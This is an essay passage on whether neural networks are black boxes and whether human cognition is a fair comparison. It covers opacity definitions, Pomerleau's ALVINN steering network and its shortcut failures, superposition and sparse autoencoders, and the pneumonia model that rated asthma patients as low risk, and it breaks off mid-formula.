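# Neural networks as black boxes, and whether human cognition is a fair comparison

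## The black box charge and the reply that people are black boxes too

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Engineers set up the units and give the program many examples labelled with the right answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its answers mostly match the labels. The engineers do not write the rules for telling cats from dogs themselves. Networks built this way label photographs, help physicists reconstruct particle collisions and steer cars. Since at least the early 1990s, people who build them have worried that nobody can say how a network reaches its outputs.

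The worry matters most in safety-critical uses, where a failure can kill or seriously injure people or do comparable damage. Some people conclude that networks should not be used there. Others reply that nobody can say how a human brain reaches its outputs either, and that passengers still trust pilots.

### How training sets the weights

Each unit in the first layer takes in a piece of the raw input, say the brightness of one pixel, and sends that number on to units in the next layer. Every connection has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly one unit affects another. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the results, and applies some simple rule *f* to the total (a common one turns negative totals into zero):

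$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots)$$

The units between the inputs and outputs are called hidden units. A network with more than one layer of them is called "deep".

Training sets the weights. Suppose a single unit has inputs of 1 and 0.5, starting weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and a correct answer of 1 (the figures are invented). Its total is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The training program measures the error, here the square of the gap, as 0.16 and calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves both weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The weights become 0.88 and −0.36, and the same inputs now give 0.70, which is closer to 1. In a network with many layers, the program does this calculation backwards from the output using the chain rule of calculus, which is why the method is called backpropagation. Repeating these steps over enough examples produces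 a network that also does well on inputs outside its training set.

The procedure is not mysterious. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine-learning course often write their own version of backpropagation. But the weight of 0.88 came from the arithmetic and nobody chose it, and the same is true of every weight in a real network.

### Why a printout does not help

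AlexNet, a well-known network for labelling photographs, has over 60 million weights. Anyone with the file could print them, and at 5,000 to a page they would fill more than 12,000 pages. In the Nautilus article *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, the computer scientist Jason Yosinski said that to claim some understanding of the network, "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers."

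A trained network is hard to interpret partly because it has so many weights, and partly because what it has learned is spread across them. In an ordinary program, a reader can look for the line that sounds an alarm above a certain speed and ask whether the limit is sensible. A trained network has no such line, and the effect of any one weight depends on many others. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, compares this to the brain in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a reprint of Davide Castelvecchi's October 2016 Nature article. He suggests that the first digit of your phone number is probably stored in a bunch of synapses somewhere near the other digits, but no well-defined sequence of bits in the brain encodes the number.

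Someone with enough patience could work through a printout of the network's weights by hand and confirm its output. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a paper partly about programs that search for scientific results, argues that no one can find in those weights the judgement that made the program drop one line of search, change that judgement for a reason, and see what the program would then have kept. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that although the mathematics is exact, generally nobody can read it as a statement about the thing the network models.

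Weights may also be the wrong place to look. Many networks form internal representations of abstract properties of their inputs, and Zednik (2019) observes in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that these do not map neatly onto individual weights. Knowing the representations would probably explain more than knowing the weights. Researchers in interpretability, the effort to understand how models produce their outputs, look for these representations, but whether they will always find something satisfying is an open question. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) does not guarantee that they will. It expects only that a network can be described in some way that is shorter than a full list of its weights and activity, and it expects the same of the brain.

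Here, a system is a black box if people can observe its inputs and outputs but those who rely on it do not understand how it works inside. A network can therefore be a black box even when all its weights are available for inspection. Opacity is the property of being a black box for a given person and purpose.

### Opaque to whom, and for what

Some black boxes are black because somebody keeps them shut. US courts use an algorithm called COMPAS to estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, class it as a black box to outsiders because it is proprietary, while its documentation suggests that it is not too complex to follow. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, describes the same arrangement at a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", when the bank itself could find out why. Disclosure would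 cure opacity of this kind. It would do very little for AlexNet, whose complexity defeats its own makers, and it is complexity that the safety argument is about. (There is also a middling case, where the code is available and perfectly clear to a programmer but the person affected cannot read code.)

Most of this literature starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity. He calls a system opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know every "epistemically relevant" element of it. Zednik explains that an element might be a step in turning the input into the output, and that it is relevant if the person can cite it to explain another step or the final result.

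A system can be opaque only to a particular person, and what that person needs to know depends on what they are trying to do. Zednik gives the example of a program that scores loan applicants for risk. The teller who enters the data has to know what goes in the income field and which output to pass on. A developer who wants to fix the program has to find the internal variables that shape the score and be able to change them. The applicant has to live with the decision, and the regulator checks the program against anti-discrimination law. A list of weights would help almost none of them. The same program could be transparent enough for the teller and opaque to the developer.

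In science too, the need for an explanation depends on the purpose. A physicist who only wants to know how an experiment will turn out can use a network that predicts it well, even without an explanation, but one who wants a theory needs more than prediction. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes prediction as necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding.

Humphreys also described a stronger kind of opacity, in which a person cannot come to know a system's relevant elements at all. He meant "cannot" in the practical sense, given limited time, money and computing power, so better tools can move the boundary. Müller, by contrast, argues for a "deep" opacity that even expert analysts cannot remove, however carefully they build the system.

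### Four questions that run together

People who complain that a network "cannot explain itself" may mean any of several things. A hypothetical case from Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, in the Scientific American article helps to separate them. Engineers train a network on old mammograms, labelled by whether the woman later developed breast cancer. The network then flags a woman whose tissue looks healthy, perhaps because it has detected a marker unknown to medicine.

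*What mechanism produced the output?* A full answer would describe the process inside the network, including which properties of the image tipped it towards "cancer" and how it combined them.

*Can the system report that mechanism?* An image classifier cannot, because it outputs only a label. A doctor or a chatbot can give a self-report, an account of how they reached an answer. That account may not be faithful, meaning it may not describe the process that actually produced the answer.

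*Can anybody justify the output?* A justification is a reason that supports a decision and others can check, whether or not it caused the decision. If a radiologist has a bad feeling about a scan and orders a biopsy, a positive result justifies operating, even though it played no part in the bad feeling.

To judge whether the system is reliable, one needs to know how often it is right and for which patients. This requires a record of outcomes, but in principle nobody needs to look inside the system.

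One of these questions can have a good answer while another has a bad one. Vedaldi's network might be very reliable and still leave the woman and her doctors without a justification for a serious decision. He notes that choosing a preventive mastectomy is hard even when the reason is a known genetic variant, and that it could be harder when nobody knows what the risk factor is. Conversely, many people can give fluent, checkable reasons for forecasts that turn out wrong.

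Even definitions of opacity address different questions. Humphreys's version concerns the elements of the process, which is the question about mechanism. Müller prefers a later version by the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, on which a process is opaque to people who cannot survey the steps of its *justification*. He thinks this is closer to what bothers the public. Someone who asks why their credit card application failed wants a reason, and a causal history of the computation would not satisfy them. The reason does not have to come from the machine. In his view, people at present want the humans who act on a system's output to be able to explain their own decisions. Ellie Dobson, a data scientist quoted in Scientific American, made the same point when she said that if a decision on interest rates went wrong, the Bank of England could not blame a black box.

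### The opacity argument

Not every early sceptic was worried about opacity. A. K. Dewdney, a mathematician and computer scientist, included neural networks in a 1997 book about bad science, alongside cold fusion and the imaginary N-rays. Ansible's *Yes, We Have No Neutrons*, a review with the same title as the book, describes his target as the overselling of networks as a "universal solvent for computational problems", when real systems performed far below the hype. This complaint concerns the fourth question, and better results could answer it. Some arrived in 2012, when a team under Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto beat every other approach by a wide margin at classifying photographs from a database of 1.2 million, though these results did not explain how the networks worked.

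In its safety-critical form the opacity argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody can say how a trained neural network reaches its outputs.
2. If nobody can say how a system reaches its outputs, nobody can foresee its failures.
3. A part in a safety-critical system must have failures that people can foresee.
4. So nobody should use neural networks as parts of safety-critical systems.

Whether the first premise is true depends on who "nobody" refers to and what counts as saying how. Most of the dispute is over the second premise, because it moves from a claim about mechanism to a claim about reliability. The thought behind it is sensible, since engineers who understand how a system works can usually work out the conditions in which it will fail. Without that understanding, they have only the cases they happened to test.

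Some findings fit the premise rather well. In 2014 a team that included Jeff Clune, then at the University of Wyoming, produced images that look like noise or abstract patterns to people but that networks labelled as familiar objects, such as black and yellow stripes labelled as a school bus. The same images also fooled networks trained on other data. Few people would have predicted these errors from a good score on ordinary photographs. The experiment shows that the failures were surprising, but not that opacity caused them, and the researchers found them by probing the networks.

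The opposing view is that people often trust a tool before they understand it. Doboszewski and Elder cite the philosophy of scientific instruments, where microscopes are the standard example, and computational reliabilism, which holds that researchers may believe an algorithm's results if the process yields trustworthy results most of the time. But they say astronomers should rely on an opaque method only where other methods provide independent checks. Results that are trustworthy most of the time may not be enough for an engineer designing brakes.

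"Foresee" is also ambiguous in the second and third premises. An insurer can foresee roughly how many of its customers will crash next year without knowing which ones. Testing may be enough if engineers only need to know how often the system will fail, but it is much harder to learn from testing which situations will make it fail.

### The human comparison

Baldi's advice to scientists in the Scientific American article was to embrace deep learning and not fuss too much about the black box, since they all carry one in their heads. They trust their brains constantly, he said, and "you have no idea how your brain works." Stéphane Mallat, an applied mathematician at the École Polytechnique in Paris, made a related point about expertise. Ask a doctor for the grounds of a diagnosis and the doctor will give some. Yet it takes twenty years to make a good doctor, he said, "because the information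 is just not in books." (The philosopher Michael Polanyi's name for what the books leave out is tacit knowledge, knowledge that people can use but cannot fully state.)

As an answer to the opacity argument, the comparison goes like this.

1. Nobody can say how a human brain reaches most of its judgements, and that includes the brain's owner.
2. People rely on human judgement in safety-critical work all the same.
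3. So people do not treat opacity by itself as a reason to keep a judge or an operator out of such work.
4. So opacity by itself is no reason to keep neural networks out of it.

Baldi was talking to scientists about research, where a wrong output typically wastes time and money, so applying his remark to brakes and ventilators goes beyond what he was discussing. The comparison with the brain can also support caution. In the same article, Clune warned that researchers are "no closer to understanding" their networks than they are a human brain.

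The reply can mean two things. On one reading, it is a demand that people and networks meet the same standard, and some philosophers call asking more of the machine a double standard. Anyone who argues this way needs to say what the standard for people is. Müller notes that it varies a great deal with context. Nobody has to justify recognising a friend across the street, but in legal decisions and safety-critical settings people face extremely high demands to justify what they do, and these demands are often written down. Equal treatment might then mean asking networks for more than they can currently give, or asking more of people.

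The other, narrower reading is only that opacity does not imply unreliability, with the brain as a counterexample to the second premise of the opacity argument. One reliable system that nobody understands would be enough, whether or not it was a brain. This reading does not affect the third premise. A safety-critical part may still need failures that people can foresee, as long as they can foresee them by some means other than inspecting the mechanism. But a counterexample about brains does not show whether a particular neural network is reliable, and engineers can find that out only by examining that network.

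## A 1990 steering network small enough to inspect

In the early 1990s, a neural network with fewer than 5,000 weights steered a converted Chevy van along test roads. The whole network could be printed on a single sheet. Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, built it and named it ALVINN, for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. It failed on the road at least twice, and both times he worked out why. ALVINN is therefore a good test of the second premise of the opacity argument, that nobody can foresee the failures of an opaque system.

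### From camera image to steering wheel

Pomerleau's 1990 conference paper, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes a network with a single layer of five hidden units. Software shrinks the camera image to 30 by 32 pixels, which gives 960 inputs. Every input connects to every hidden unit, and every hidden unit connects to each of 30 output units. The outputs in the middle of the row stand for driving straight ahead, and those further out stand for increasingly sharp turns.

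A later version had only four hidden units. Waibel, in *ALVINN*, a set of lecture slides, counts its weights:

$$961 \times 4 + 5 \times 30 = 3{,}994$$

The 961 is the 960 pixels plus one constant input, which lets a hidden unit shift its total up or down. The 5 is the four hidden units plus another such constant.

The network does not have to pick a single output unit. Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a sister paper, sets the target for each output unit *i* as

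$$x_i = e^{-d_i^2/10}$$

where $d_i$ is the unit's distance along the row from the correct steering direction. This makes a small hill of activity. If the correct direction falls halfway between two units, both have a target of 0.98, the next ones out 0.80, then 0.54, and so on down. On the road, the software finds the most active unit and steers towards the centre of mass of the hill around it, so the wheel can settle between two units. The hill also makes training easier, because two slightly different views of a road then need only slightly different outputs.

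Training took about five minutes. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour while the program took in camera images and used the driver's steering direction as the right answer. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so these images would never show the network how to recover from drifting off it. The network would also lose what it had learned about curves after a long straight stretch. Pomerleau's program dealt with both problems by shifting and rotating each image in 14 different ways, as though the van were somewhere else on the road, and calculating the steering that would bring it back. It kept a store of 200 images and replaced 15 of them at each step. After about 50 steps, the network could process 25 images a second and drive at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour. Later networks drove a different vehicle at up to 55 miles per hour.

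Pomerleau never specified what a road looks like. The hidden units came to respond to the lines on roads with painted lanes, and to road edges and road-shaped patches of even brightness on single-lane roads. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property that a network represents internally in this way.

### Reading the weights

Each weight going into a hidden unit belongs to one pixel, so Pomerleau could print a unit's 960 pixel weights as a picture, with white squares for positive weights and black for negative. His doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), includes several of these pictures. One shows a road-shaped white region on the left, and the same unit has positive weights to the outputs for a sharp left turn. This makes sense because if the road appears on the left of the image, the van has drifted right and needs to turn left.

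The same unit makes less sense on a closer look, because it also has some positive weights on the right side of the image and gives weak support to a slight right turn. Another hidden unit responds to a road slightly left or slightly right of centre, and supports a shallow turn in either direction. Nobody could tell from that unit alone which way the van would go, because that depends on the other units. A unit from a third network clearly detects the left edge of the road, but it has a column of large weights at the far right of the image that Pomerleau found "puzzling". So even with four or five hidden units, what the network had learned was spread across them.

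He therefore added a method he called sensitivity analysis. He fed the network road images in which the road's position and angle changed step by step, and recorded a hidden unit's activity for each one. He then multiplied that activity by the weight of the unit's connection to the correct output to get the unit's contribution to that output. In one network, two of the four hidden units lowered the correct output for almost every road. This looked like a fault until he ran the same analysis on an incorrect output and found that these two units were suppressing the wrong answers.

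The method could also expose a bad network. Pomerleau trained one on a stretch of road with no left turns and left out the shifted images. Its weights looked normal, but the analysis showed that it strongly suppressed the correct output whenever the road called for a left turn. He already knew about the missing left turns, so this was only a check on the method. Still, it shows in this small case that engineers can find a network's failures without waiting for them to happen, at least when someone thinks to vary the right thing.

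### A ditch and a bridge

Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction, but in the other direction the van swerved from side to side, though it stayed on the road. The 1990 paper explains that he then examined the hidden units and found only weak detectors for the road itself, since road and roadside looked much alike. The network had been steering mainly by the position of the ditch, which was on the left when the van drove the other way.

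The better-known failure happened in 1991. According to Scientific American, a Humvee carrying Pomerleau suddenly swerved as it approached a bridge, and he avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. Back in the lab, he tested the network on many different images before he found the cause. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the road's direction, and the bridge had no grass.

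The thesis describes what is probably the same event in more detail. Pomerleau had trained a network on two miles of a divided highway. It drove for about four miles, then swerved at a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge, and the safety driver took over. During training, a dark triangle of grass had filled the upper left corner of nearly every image. A bigger triangle meant that the van was further to the left and should steer further right, so the network learned large weights in the upper corners of the image and small ones in the middle and at the bottom. On test images where a guardrail replaced the grass, the network's steering error more than doubled.

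The large corner weights could be inspected before the van reached the bridge, but they show only that the network uses the corner of the image. To recognise the danger, Pomerleau also had to know that bridges have no grass verges, and to think of bridges at the time. An engineer can learn what a network depends on by inspecting it, but needs knowledge of roads to judge whether that feature will always be there.

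Once he knew the cause, he retrained the network while the software altered three out of every four image presentations, either painting in a false object or changing the brightness of a real one, mostly near the upper corners. The corner weights shrank, and the network came to depend mainly on the line at the left of the lane. Its best run on the same highway was 21.2 miles, over the same bridge, and ended only where the width of the road changed. Adding random speckle to the images, an obvious remedy chosen without knowing the cause, had made the steering worse because it hid the thin lane markings but left the big patch of grass visible.

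### Shortcuts

The ditch and the grass are both shortcuts, cues that predict the right answer in the training data but fail when conditions change. Using such cues was not a mistake by the standard applied in training, since the grass did indicate where the road was going for miles.

This is also why more driving might not have helped. Pomerleau points out in the thesis that a network trained on a longer stretch would meet only a few bridges among many miles of road beside grass. Backpropagation lowers the total error over all the images, and the network could achieve that by steering more accurately beside grass, even if it steered very badly on bridges.

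Engineers can create shortcuts by accident. When Pomerleau's software shifted an image sideways, it had to fill in a strip that the camera had not seen, and an early version smeared the nearest pixels across it. Pomerleau, in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, reports that the length of the smear correlated with the correct steering direction, so the network learned to use it. On a real road there was no smear, and the network drove poorly. A better way of filling the strip cut the steering error on 100 test images by 37%.

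An average score on familiar roads doesn't reveal these shortcuts. On a 140-metre test section of a single-lane road, one ALVINN network kept the van an average of 6.9 centimetres from the centre, against 5.7 for the human driver. Those averages are close, but they don't show what either would do at a bridge. The shortcuts came from the training images, and the network's opacity kept them hidden until the van swerved.

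### Why the method does not scale

Pomerleau presented his analysis as evidence that neural networks "are not just black boxes." He had a fair case for ALVINN, but three things that helped him are missing in a large modern network.

His weights could be displayed as recognisable pictures because the hidden units were connected directly to pixels. In a deep network, most weights connect one hidden unit to another, and a picture of them shows nothing a person would recognise. He also had two simple quantities to vary, the position and angle of the road. He conceded that such quantities might be harder to find for tasks like speech recognition, and it is hard to think of two that would cover every input a language model can receive. Finally, with only four hidden units, he could examine them all together and see how they compensated for each other's gaps. Nobody could do that with AlexNet, and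 today's language models are many times larger.

Examining every unit in a large network would still leave the difficulty that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that neuroscientists know the same phenomenon in brains and usually call it "mixed selectivity". One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

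### Three features in two units

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed superposition in very small networks that had to compress a list of features into a narrow layer and then recover it. A case with three features and two units is small enough to work out by hand.

Suppose the features are a road edge (A), a shadow (B) and a cat (C). With two units, the state of the layer is a point on a flat sheet, where one unit gives the horizontal position and the other the vertical. Give each feature its own direction on the sheet, 120 degrees apart:

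$$W_A = (1,\ 0), \quad W_B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad W_C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If the features are present with strengths $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$, the layer holds the sum

$$h = x_A W_A + x_B W_B + x_C W_C$$

To read a feature back out, the network multiplies *h* by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds the results. The product of any direction with itself is 1, and the product of any two different directions is −0.5. So the reading for A is

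$$x_A - 0.5\,x_B - 0.5\,x_C$$

and the other two work the same way. The unwanted terms are called interference. As a last step the network turns negative readings into zero.

| Features present | The two units hold | Raw readings for A, B, C | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

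With one feature present, the interference is negative and the last step removes all of it, so the network can recover whichever of the three features is present from two units without error. With two present, each comes back at half strength, and with all three, the directions cancel and the network recovers none of them.

This arrangement works better when features rarely turn up together. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, the squared error averages about 0.004 per image, compared with about 0.05 if A and B get a unit each and C is ignored. If each is present half the time, ignoring C gives the smaller error, 0.50 compared with 0.56. Elhage and colleagues found this pattern when they trained networks of this kind. The networks kept only as many features as they had units when features were common, and packed in more, at overlapping directions, as features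 became rarer.

The first of the two units has a value of 1 for a road edge and −0.5 for either a shadow or a cat. It has no single meaning for an inspector to find, however long they study it. The features lie along directions that combine both units, and the inspector does not know those directions in advance.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from toy models to real networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* argues that treating each feature as a single direction will give only a partial understanding of nonlinear networks.

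### Pulling the features apart

If features do lie along hidden directions, a program may be able to find them. The most widely discussed tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network with a narrower purpose that researchers train on the activity of the first. It builds on decades of work on what statisticians call dictionary learning.

Take the activity *h* of some layer in the model under study. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer list of numbers *f*, the "dictionary entries", and then tries to rebuild *h* from that list. In a common version, training reduces

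$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activity and no $f_i$ is negative. The left-hand term penalises poor rebuilding. The right-hand term penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets how much that matters. The hope is that each entry ends up standing for one feature, so that a person can look at the inputs that activate it and give it a name. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, report that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features this way from models with billions of weights.

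An autoencoder can learn an entry for a feature that the model under study doesn't have. When a road edge and a shadow appear together, the two units have the values (0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder can rebuild that point from the entries for A and B, each at strength 1, with a penalty of 2λ. But the point is also at distance 1 from the centre, in a different direction from A and B, so a single extra entry for "edge with shadow" would rebuild it equally well with a penalty of λ. If edges and shadows often occur together, training will favour the combined entry.

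*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists fused entries of this kind among the known faults. It also describes the opposite fault, in which a feature for punctuation marks splits into separate entries for commas, full stops and question marks. None of these entries represents punctuation in general, which may be what the model uses. Enlarging the dictionary often just causes more splitting. In a related fault called absorption, a more specific entry takes over some of the cases that a general entry should cover, which makes the general entry an unreliable detector.

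### How much the tools recover

Nobody can calculate what share of a current language model's features such tools recover, because nobody has a complete list of those features to compare against. Researchers can calculate this only on artificial data, where they put the features in themselves.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this with four types of autoencoder. In the simplest setting, three of the four recovered almost none of the true features, even though they rebuilt the data well. One of these, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 features, counting a feature as found if the autoencoder had an entry within about 37 degrees of its direction. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. In a more varied setting, TopK found 43% and the others 7 to 9%, and nearly all the features they found were among the most frequent. The paper reports a similar gap between good rebuilding and poor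 recovery on the activity of real language models.

The bias towards frequent features is a problem for safety because failures like the one at the bridge happen in rare conditions, and the features that matter there may also be rare. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that specialised sampling of the training data improves access to rare concepts, so this part of the problem may be fixable. The survey also recommends that researchers report separately how well a tool rebuilds the activity, how many known features it recovers, and whether the model behaves the same when the rebuilt activity replaces the original.

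*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that some other common measures give high scores even when the dictionary's directions are random and untrained. Tests of whether an entry can control a particular behaviour do distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones. According to the review, an autoencoder that rebuilds nearly all of a network's activity may still drop something important, because a small component of that activity can have a large effect on what the network does. Repeated training runs can also assign similar information to different directions.

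Some researchers instead trace how a model handled one input, such as the addition problem given to a language model that is discussed later. Extending this to an account of the whole model is much harder. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) identifies a central obstacle that comes from superposition. When features share units, some of the apparent connections between them are side effects of the sharing, like the −0.5 in the example above. Someone who reads the weights has to separate these from the connections that the model's computation depends on.

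### Two views of the prospects

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that recent progress had made it realistic to aim for something like an MRI scan for AI models, which would reveal their faults before release. He also thought researchers were in a race, since models might become very powerful before the scan was ready.

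Neel Nanda's interpretability group at Google DeepMind has given up on fully reverse-engineering large models. It prefers to pick concrete problems, such as detecting a particular kind of bad behaviour, and to judge a tool by whether it helps more than simpler methods do. Barez and colleagues list both approaches, which they call "ambitious" and "pragmatic", among six current research directions. They think it is unclear whether today's methods are suitable and sufficient for the critical failures that behavioural testing catches poorly.

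The results on artificial data support Nanda's caution more than Amodei's hope, at least about sparse autoencoders, but they do not rule out that hope. One design recovered nearly every feature in the easiest setting, and somebody may invent a better tool. But an engineer deciding this year whether to rely on a large network cannot count on inspection to reveal a dependence like the steering network's reliance on grass.

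The two programmes would also counter the opacity argument in different ways. A complete account of a model would make the argument's first premise false. A tool that reliably catches one dangerous fault would not refute that premise, but it would still let engineers foresee the fault.

### What engineers can do to a network and not to a brain

Even without good tools, engineers have kinds of access to a network that nobody has to a living person's brain.

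- They can read every weight exactly, and record the activity of every unit while the network handles an input.
- They can run the same input again from the same starting state, or change one thing in it and run it again. (Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so here the engineer has to fix the random numbers too.)
- They can switch off a unit or a whole group of units, see what changes, and switch it back on.
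- They can copy the network, retrain the copy on different examples and compare the two.

Neuroscientists can do limited versions of some of these. Pomerleau modelled his sensitivity analysis on classic experiments in which researchers showed an animal many images and recorded which ones made a given neuron respond. He could go further because he also knew exactly how much each hidden unit affected the output. In people, doctors can record from some cells during surgery, and researchers can briefly disrupt a patch of the brain's surface with a magnetic field. Neuroscientists cannot measure every synapse in a living brain or return the brain to its state before the subject saw a picture.

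This weakens the human comparison on one point, because a network and a brain may be equally hard to understand and still differ in what an investigator can do after a failure. When a human driver swerves at a bridge, investigators can ask why, but the driver's answer may be wrong. With ALVINN, Pomerleau could give the retrained network the same guardrail image on which the old one had failed and check that it now steered correctly.

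## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained several computer models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One of them, a list of readable rules, rated patients with a history of asthma as at lower risk than average, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same thing about asthma and they could not tell what else it had learned.

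### One decision, eight models

A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia must either admit the patient to hospital or send them home with antibiotics. Hospital care costs many times more, and hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. The researchers hoped a model could identify the patients who would be safe at home.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. Clinical experts chose 46 findings that might bear on survival, including age, temperature, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a rule learner, a small neural network with eight hidden units and about 600 weights,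 and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each finding a weight and adds them up.

The researchers scored each model by taking the patients it rated most likely to survive and counting how many had died. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% had died. They repeated this for groups from 10% to 60% of the patients, and the death rates for any two models never differed by more than one percentage point. They estimated that reliably comparing logistic regression with one of the other models would require about 450,000 patients on average.

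The paper already listed the network's "black-box nature" as a weakness, partly because it was hard to add medical knowledge that was missing from the data.

### The rule about asthma

The rule learner produced rules that a doctor could read. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues give the example that a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level is at low risk. A finished model contained between 90 and 427 such rules, so it took a while to read in full.

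*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was in the records because patients with asthma who came in with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

Some invented figures show why this is dangerous. Suppose pneumonia kills 11% of all the patients in the records, but 15% of asthma patients who stay at home and 5% of those in intensive care. If nearly every asthma patient in the records went to intensive care, a model will learn a risk of about 5% for them, which is below the average. That prediction is correct for asthma patients who receive intensive care, but if a doctor uses it to send asthma patients home, 15% of them will die.

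The model estimates one quantity and the doctor needs another:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{findings, usual care}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{death} \mid \text{findings, sent home})$$

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not expose the mistake. Doctors had given those patients the usual care too, so a model that rated asthma as protective would score slightly better than one that did not. Pomerleau's van showed its error by swerving when it ran out of grass, but the pneumonia model's error would appear only after doctors began to act on its predictions, because doing so would change the care that had made them true.

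Whether the rule is a mistake depends on its use. Caruana (2017) points out in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that an insurer setting money aside for future care would want a model that rates these patients as likely to survive.

The researchers had recognized the general danger before the asthma story appeared in print. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that their approach assumed a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They could not check this because their records covered only hospital patients. Sending patients home or to hospital at random would have produced ideal data, but they rejected this as unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home. Ambrosino and colleagues had stated much the same assumption two years earlier. So anyone who knew where the records came from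 could foresee this kind of failure without understanding any of the models. The readable rule helped by identifying a group of patients for whom the assumption probably failed.

### How good the evidence is

The asthma story has become a standard argument for readable models, and parts of it rest on firmer evidence than others.

Neither the 1995 paper nor the 1997 paper mentions the rule. The published account came about two decades later from Caruana, who had worked on the project. But the pattern itself is well supported. In 2015, he and his colleagues trained a new readable model on the same 14,199 patients, and it also associated asthma with lower risk.

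The explanation is less certain. In his 2017 account, Caruana says the doctors decided the rule was "probably" a true pattern. They suggested this was because asthma patients watch their breathing closely, seek help sooner and get more aggressive care once they arrive. These are sensible guesses by people who knew the wards, but neither account gives figures on how hospitals had treated these patients.

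Later studies of other illnesses give some reason to doubt that treatment fully explains the lower risk. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a study of severe sepsis, reports that 21.6% of patients with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. All of them were critically ill, so admission to intensive care can hardly explain the gap, though these are raw figures and the groups may have differed in age or other ways. The meta-analysis *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* reports that among patients in Spanish hospitals with COVID-19, the odds of death were about 27% lower for those with asthma. If people with asthma who reach hospital are at lower risk partly for some reason other than treatment, sending them home with pneumonia would be less dangerous than the story implies.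 It might still be quite dangerous, and a hospital could not ethically test this by sending them home.

Nobody observed the asthma pattern in the neural network. Caruana and colleagues inferred that the network had "certainly" learned it because the rule learner had, and in 2017 Caruana was "pretty sure" of this. The inference is good, since both models learned from the same sort of records and the logistic regression also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma.

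The researchers set the network aside mainly because they worried that it had learned similar patterns that the rule learner had missed. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthma patients. But pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, may also have received unusually aggressive care, and the network might have learned to rate them as low risk too. The researchers chose to go forward only with models they could read, such as the logistic regression, where they could look at each weight and change the one for asthma from negative to zero or positive.

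### Reading a model one graph at a time

The 2015 model is a generalised additive model, a type that statisticians developed in the 1980s. It gives each finding its own curve and adds up the results. Caruana and colleagues also allowed a few terms that depend on two findings together. If *p* is the predicted probability of death, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

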